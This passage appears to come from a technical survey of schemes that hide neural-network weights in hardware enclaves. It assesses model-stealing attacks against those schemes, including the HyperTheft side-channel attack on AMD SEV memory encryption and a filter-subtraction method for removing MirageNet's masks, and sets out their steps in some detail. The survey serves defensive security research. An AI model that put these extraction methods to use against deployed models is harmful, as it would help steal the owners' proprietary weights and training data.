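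TEESlice, as published, isn't vulnerable to either attack. Its masks are fresh random numbers in every position, so they don't lie in a smaller space that an attacker could learn. Its check on the GPU uses a secret list that never leaves the enclave. But a developer who made the masks by combining a small stock of them, to use fewer pads, would introduce the same weakness, and an attacker could then filter out the masks and solve for the slices.

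### Reading an enclave through its encrypted memory

The second assumption is that the attacker cannot use side channels against the enclave. Zhang and colleagues and Saini and colleagues both make this assumption, as does *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which the attacker can observe only what enters and leaves the enclave. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the assumption fails.

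These side-channel attacks exploit the way AMD SEV encrypts memory. When a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted version is also the same. The machine's operator can't decrypt it but can see whether it changed. For example, suppose a network calculates −2, −5 and 3 in turn, applies a ReLU to each, and writes the results to one address. The written values are 0, 0 and 3, so the encrypted value stays the same after the second write and changes after the third. The operator learns that the first two results were equal, and can guess that both were zero.

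One observation like this reveals almost nothing, but a single run of a network can produce millions of them. They still don't reveal individual weights, because the enclave loads the weights before the run and writes only intermediate results during it. Yuan and colleagues therefore train a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the set of weights for another network. The attack has four steps:

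1. The attacker collects data of the same general type as the victim's, such as natural photographs, but of different classes. They divide these into about 28 tasks with two classes each and train a small network for each task.
2. They run these networks and record which memory writes repeat the previous value.
3. They train the hypernetwork to turn each recording into weights that solve the corresponding task. It first compresses the recording to 64 numbers.
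4. They record the victim at work and feed the recording to the hypernetwork, which produces a working copy.

The attacker needs one recording for a victim with two classes and at least ten for a victim with ten classes. The attacker does not need the victim's architecture, its labels or any images of its classes. In the table, "vote" means the attacker generated several copies from the same recordings and used their most common answer. All the victims were 90% to 95% accurate.

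| Victim | Task | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Chest X-rays, two classes | 86–89% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10, two classes | 78–82% |
| Vision transformer, attention layers only | CIFAR-10, two classes | 79–88% |
| ResNet | ImageNet, ten classes | 68–73% |
| ResNet | ImageNet, ten classes, vote of 21 | 91–94% |

These accuracies are well above guessing, but they may overstate how much the memory reveals about the weights. A recording also depends on the image the victim is processing, and the copy learns to recognise that image's class. *Cipher Steal* (2025) uses the same leak to recover a network's inputs, so some of HyperTheft's success may come from the image. Recording an untrained victim would help separate the two effects, but Yuan and colleagues do not report such a test. Their membership inference results suggest that the recordings do reveal something about the victim itself.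 Membership inference using the copies was right 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% to 81% with the victim's real weights.

For the ResNets, Yuan and colleagues simulated the recording because the tool they needed did not work with current AMD software. They report that simulated and real recordings were identical for the programs they could compare. For the vision transformer, they made the recording with a working tool.

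HyperTheft also reduced the number of labels an attacker needed to match the victim's accuracy. A copy that started from random weights needed labels for at least 80% as many images as the victim's training set contained, while one that started from HyperTheft's weights needed about 15%. The benchmark's attacker has less than 1% but starts with a public pre-trained model, which neither of these copies had, so it is unclear how much HyperTheft would add to that attack.

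### Why full shielding suffers too

The ResNets ran entirely inside the enclave, so the leak weakens full shielding as well as partitions. An attacker can therefore steal a model from a partition with a relative accuracy of 1.00, because the fully shielded version could be stolen too. The ratio could even improve without either model becoming safer. If the side channel helped the black-box attacker most, the baseline would rise and a poor partition would seem closer to full protection.

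The attack also worked when the enclave held only the transformer's attention layers, so shielding less of the model does not prevent it. TEESlice may also be vulnerable, because it runs non-linear steps such as ReLU in the enclave, and Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the repeated values to such steps. But they did not test TEESlice, and their list of affected hardware (AMD SEV, ARM CCA, Intel TDX and newer versions of SGX) does not include the TrustZone enclaves in phones.

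Leaks can also come from sources other than encrypted memory. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on SGX in which the attacker observes which parts of memory an activation function (a non-linear step such as ReLU) accesses. The attack recovers the first layer's weights with an average error below 1%, using 20 queries per input for each weight. *DNN Latency Sequencing* describes how to recover a network's architecture from SGX by interrupting the enclave after each instruction. This matters less here because the benchmark's attacker already knows the architecture.

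### What defenders can do

Most designers of partitions leave side channels to the hardware makers. Some newer hardware helps: Intel TDX, for instance, returns zeros when outside software tries to read the encrypted memory. To benefit, owners of existing devices would have to replace them, and Yuan and colleagues note that an attacker with physical access could still read the data on its way to the memory chips. An earlier proposal would randomise the encryption so that equal values no longer look equal. According to Yuan and colleagues, it slows programs considerably, and vendors have not adopted it.

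Yuan and colleagues suggest a software fix instead, adding a little random noise to each intermediate result before writing it to memory. Networks usually tolerate small errors, and further training could make them more tolerant, but the researchers did not measure how the noise would affect speed or accuracy. The fix may also work poorly with TEESlice, because its rounding to 256 levels would often erase very small noise, and noise large enough to survive the rounding would be more likely to reduce accuracy.

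## Other later defences and what they were tested against

TEESlice requires the owner to train the model in a particular way, so a company with a finished model would have to train it again. *TensorShield*, by Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), protects a model that has already been trained. (They are not the team behind ShadowNet.) Like the five schemes in the benchmark, TensorShield selects the parts to hide after training, but it does so separately for each model. Other teams have split the model into two networks that work together or looked for stronger disguises than those ArrowMatch removed.

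### Choosing critical tensors after training

A tensor here is one block of weights, such as all the filters in a convolution layer. Sun and colleagues think that the earlier schemes failed because they always hid the same part of the network. A thief wants the model's ability to make decisions, and the tensors responsible for it may lie at any depth and differ from one data set to the next. TensorShield therefore gives each tensor a score:

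criticality = average of (∂L/∂w × Δw) × (1 − similarity)

The average covers all the weights w in the tensor, Δw is a weight's latest change in training, and L is the model's error. The first factor estimates how much a typical weight helped to reduce the error. Averaging prevents large tensors from scoring highly just because of their size.

TensorShield measures the similarity between two heat maps, one from the victim and one from the public model, that show which parts of an image influence the decision. If the maps are alike, the attacker can get much the same tensor from the public model, so hiding it achieves little. For example, a tensor with a first factor of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.04, while one with a first factor of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.24, so TensorShield would shield the second one first.

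To decide how many tensors to shield, the owner simulates the benchmark's attack and shields more tensors until the copy's accuracy is at most one percentage point above its accuracy under full shielding. The owner doesn't have to train each copy for the usual 100 passes, because the loss in the early passes predicts the outcome. When three or five tensors of a VGG16 model were shielded, the copy's loss started much lower than under full shielding, a sign that the unshielded tensors revealed too much. With nine or ten shielded, the loss curves nearly matched. The search needed an average of 10.9 passes per copy, which largely answers the objection in the benchmark study that such searches take too much computation.

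### How well TensorShield did

Sun and colleagues tested four image classifiers on four data sets. The attacker had the public model and labels for at most 1% of the training data. Compared with full shielding, the stolen copies were on average 1.03 times as accurate, and membership inference did no better. Sun and colleagues show the individual accuracies only in a chart. If the ratio for unprotected models were 4.28, as in the benchmark, the attacker would have recovered about 1% of the accuracy gap between full shielding and no protection.

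For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield hid only about 8% of the weights, while shielding four deep layers hid more than 85% and still failed. The benchmark found that the same model needed full shielding, but it counted operations, not weights. In the usual ResNet18 for small images, the first nine convolution layers hold about 6% of the weights but do about half of the multiplications, so shielding a small share of the weights can still give the enclave a lot of work.

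The running times for ResNet18 on a phone development board fit this explanation:

| Data set | Whole model in the enclave | GroupCover | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s |
| STL-10 | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.821 s | Out of memory | 0.863 s |

Across all the models tested on the board, TensorShield was on average 4.32 times as fast as full shielding. This saving is much larger than the 17% that the lowest-overhead scheme in the benchmark's search would have achieved.

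The security result is less convincing, because the owner chooses which tensors to protect using the same kind of attack that later tests the choice. A different attack might do better, such as one that freezes the exposed tensors and trains only the missing ones. Sun and colleagues also appear to have trained the copies with a starting learning rate of 0.1, the setting that may have weakened the benchmark's attackers.

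The data passing in and out of the enclave is a more serious problem. TensorShield masks an intermediate result only if it differs noticeably between training images and new ones, since such a difference would help membership inference. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it used no masks. An attacker who reads the inputs and outputs of a shielded convolution can solve for its weights, as Li and colleagues warned. A ReLU inside the enclave would hide only the negative outputs. The threat model lets the attacker control everything outside the enclave, but the stealing test does not use this data.

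When the phone's GPU is faster, TensorShield also sends critical tensors to the GPU in disguised form. Their secrecy then depends on the disguise and no longer on which tensors were chosen.

### Two networks that work together

*MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) runs a complete network on the GPU and a much thinner companion network in the enclave. Each layer of the GPU network passes part of its output to the companion, which corrects the final prediction and sends back only the label. An attacker watching the traffic between the two therefore cannot see the outputs of the companion's hidden layers.

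The companion network in the enclave can be tiny. In one example, an exposed convolution layer has 4,800 weights (3 input channels, 64 output channels and 5 × 5 filters), while its counterpart in the enclave has 25 (one input channel, one output channel and one 5 × 5 filter). The owner trains both networks together from random weights, so that the exposed one relies on its companion. Starting from a public model would make the exposed network too good on its own.

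The main security result is an accuracy gap of up to 18.6% between the complete system and the exposed network running alone. The overhead was 0.99% for VGG-7, a small image classifier, on a Raspberry Pi. In the security test, the attacker copies the exposed network and uses it unchanged, much as in the naive copying tests that made earlier disguises look safe. The gap shows how much less accurate this copy is than the protected model, but not how it compares with a black-box copy.

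Another experiment in the same paper suggests how to improve the attack. Liu and colleagues took LeNet-5, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced its last layer with a random one. Training on 1% of the data restored the network's original accuracy within 20 passes. They present this as a weakness of DarkneTZ and eNNclave, but an attacker could do the same to MirrorNet's exposed network. Its earlier layers have also learned from the private data, so a new last layer might make them useful without the companion.

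In *TBNet*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object that MirrorNet reveals the protected model's architecture. Ziyu Liu is the first author of both papers. Like MirrorNet, TBNet has two branches and sends data only from the exposed branch to the hidden one, but its exposed branch starts as the victim model and its hidden branch starts with the same architecture. At each layer, the enclave adds the exposed branch's output to the hidden branch's output and uses the sum as the input to the hidden branch's next layer.

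The owner trains both branches together and repeatedly removes the least important 10% of the channels until the model loses too much accuracy. The owner then restores the exposed branch to its state before the last removal. This makes the two architectures differ, so the attacker cannot read the hidden architecture directly from the exposed one. This adds little protection against the benchmark's attacker, who already knows the architecture or an equivalent one.

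A more important concern is that the exposed branch may retain too much of what the victim model learned. The training objective rewards correct answers from the combined model and penalises unnecessary channels, but it has no term that makes the exposed branch worse on its own. The hidden branch may take over some of the work, but the objective doesn't force the exposed branch to lose the victim's useful filters.

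On a Raspberry Pi, TBNet reduced enclave memory use by a factor of up to 2.45 compared with full shielding and ran up to 1.22 times as fast. These gains are modest for a design that exposes a complete, privately trained branch. An attacker could test the branch by freezing it, attaching a new last layer and training that layer on a few hundred labels.

### GroupCover and its two tools

GroupCover (2024) disguises every linear layer and keeps the non-linear layers in the enclave. Its designers include Ziqi Zhang, the first author of the benchmark, and several people who later worked on ArrowMatch. They first showed how to attack existing disguises, using two tools that *MirageNet* also describes.

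The first tool, weight clustering, finds the altered weights in a scheme such as NNSplitter, which changes only 0.002% of a model's weights. A trained layer's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, but replacement values disturb the curve and form clusters. The attacker can mark those positions and retrain only the weights there.

The second tool, cosine similarity, is for schemes that disguise every weight. It matches exposed weights to public ones by comparing their directions, as ArrowMatch later did.

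GroupCover mixes the weights in groups, so that each exposed vector combines several original vectors and no longer points in the same direction as any single public vector. Undoing the mixing for a group of g vectors takes the enclave about g multiplications per output, so larger groups hide more but require more computation. GroupCover also masks all the data it sends to the GPU, which helps to explain why it was slower than full shielding for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 in Sun and colleagues' tests.

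### Adding the same mask to every filter

*MirageNet*, a preprint from January 2026, replaces the mixing with a shared mask. The owner generates several random filters, adds them together in secret proportions, and subtracts this sum from every real filter in the layer. The owner then hides the random filters among decoys and shuffles the channels.

With the same columns as before, (3, 1) and (2, 5), and the random filters (10, −4) and (−6, 8) in proportions 0.5 and 0.25, the mask is (3.5, 0). The GPU therefore holds (−0.5, 1) and (−1.5, 5). For the input (1, 2), these give 1.5 and 8.5, and the random filters give 2 and 10. The enclave calculates a single correction for the whole layer, 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5, and adds it to the first two results to get the correct outputs, 5 and 12.

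The evaluation used GroupCover's tools against several image classifiers. The attacker had the public model and up to 10% of the training data, ten times the benchmark's limit. The shares below are approximate because they come from the published average ratios.

| Scheme | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2.44 | 90% |
| SOTER | 2.25 | 78% |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 | 59% |
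| GroupCover | 1.14 | 9% |
| MirageNet | 0.56 | Below 0% |
| No shield | 2.60 | 100% |

GroupCover's result is encouraging because a competing team ran the test and allowed the attacker many labels. But the attacker's tools may have been too weak. They recovered only 59% of the gap against ShadowNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues recovered about 90% in the benchmark by subtracting pairs of filters to remove the masks.

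MirageNet's own ratio of 0.56 is so far below 1.00 that it suggests a weak attack rather than extra protection. In a further test on CIFAR-100, the copies stayed below the black-box level even with 30,000 queries, which shows only that the disguised weights are a bad starting point.

An obvious attack is to subtract one exposed filter from another, which removes the mask because every filter in a layer has the same mask in the published algorithm. In the example, (−0.5, 1) − (−1.5, 5) = (1, −4), which is the difference between the original columns. Shuffling the input channels makes such differences harder to match to the public model, but it does not change their lengths, which an attacker could compare instead. The evaluation does not list this attack.

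The preprint also looks unfinished. Its abstract claims a 16% reduction in overhead, followed by a note to insert the real value. Later sections report that MirageNet processed 71% as many images per second as an unobfuscated baseline that also used the enclave and GPU, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

### Disguising the whole calculation

In *Amulet* (December 2025), Mao and colleagues let the GPU run the entire disguised model. The enclave disguises the weights once, before the model is used. Each prediction then takes two exchanges with the enclave, one to mask the input and one to restore the output, however many layers the model has.

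Amulet multiplies a weight matrix by secret random matrices on both sides, which mixes its rows and its columns. In the same small layer, suppose the owner adds the first row to the second and then the first column to the second. The columns become (3, 4) and (5, 11). The enclave changes the input from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), and the GPU returns 5 and 17. Subtracting the first output from the second changes these to the correct result, 5 and 12.

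In a network with several layers, the mixing at the end of one layer has to cancel against the mixing at the start of the next. The cancellation would fail at a ReLU, so Amulet expands the ReLU's inputs into a larger matrix, processes them in disguised form and then shrinks the result back.

In tests on models ranging from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model and was eight to nine times as fast as running everything in the enclave. Mao and colleagues base their claim of secrecy on a mathematical proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. If the proof is right, no amount of computing power would help an attacker use the exposed weights.

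Their attacker may send any number of inputs of any kind, which makes it stronger than the benchmark's attacker, who is limited to a few hundred queries. The proof therefore has to hold even against an attacker who chooses inputs and compares them with the masked versions that leave the enclave. The flaw in ArrowCloak's security argument is a good reason for outsiders to check this proof.

### Comparing the tests

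The table shows the conditions in each scheme's tests. If a scheme relies on a proof, or its main security result does not come from a query attack, the table shows the conditions in its threat model instead. GroupCover's row describes the test in *MirageNet*. The last column covers the attacks discussed so far and comparisons in papers on competing defences.

| Scheme | What is exposed | Exposed weights trained on private data? | Did the attacker have the public starting model? | Query budget | Attacked by an outside group? |
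|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorShield | All but the critical tensors, some of which are also exposed in disguise | Yes | Yes | At most 1% of training data | No |
| TBNet | One complete branch | Yes | Not specified in the threat model | Not specified in the threat model | No |
| MirrorNet | One complete network | Yes | No, the owner starts from random weights | Not specified in the threat model | No |
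| GroupCover | All linear layers, mixed in groups | Yes | Yes | Up to 10% of training data | Yes, by the designers of TensorShield and MirageNet |
| MirageNet | Convolution layers with a shared mask | Yes | Yes | Up to 10% of training data | No |
| Amulet | The whole model, disguised | Yes | Not specified in the threat model | Unlimited | No |

All six defences expose weights that private data has influenced, which TEESlice is designed to avoid. Their scores are not comparable enough to rank them. TensorShield scored 1.03 and GroupCover 1.14, but GroupCover's attacker had up to ten times as many labels. More labels also help the black-box attacker, which may be why an unprotected model scored only 2.60 in *MirageNet*, compared with 4.28 in the benchmark.

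The victim models also differ. ResNet18 reached 60.72% on CIFAR-100 in TensorShield's tests and about 80% in the benchmark, so a thief had less accuracy to gain in TensorShield's tests. MirrorNet's 18.6% gap was measured on small networks and simple data sets, including handwritten digits, and has a different baseline from the ratios. The speeds depend on the hardware. GroupCover ran on a phone board in one comparison and processed thousands of images per second in the other.

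None of the 2026 attacks described earlier (Collapse by Zhou and colleagues, ArrowRevelio, and the attacks by Saini and colleagues) was tested on any of these six schemes.

MirageNet may still be vulnerable to a similar method. Apart from its decoys and shuffled input channels, it fits Zhou and colleagues' general formula, and its mask has a single direction, like ArrowCloak's. GroupCover and Amulet, however, mix several original columns together, which none of these attacks is designed to undo.
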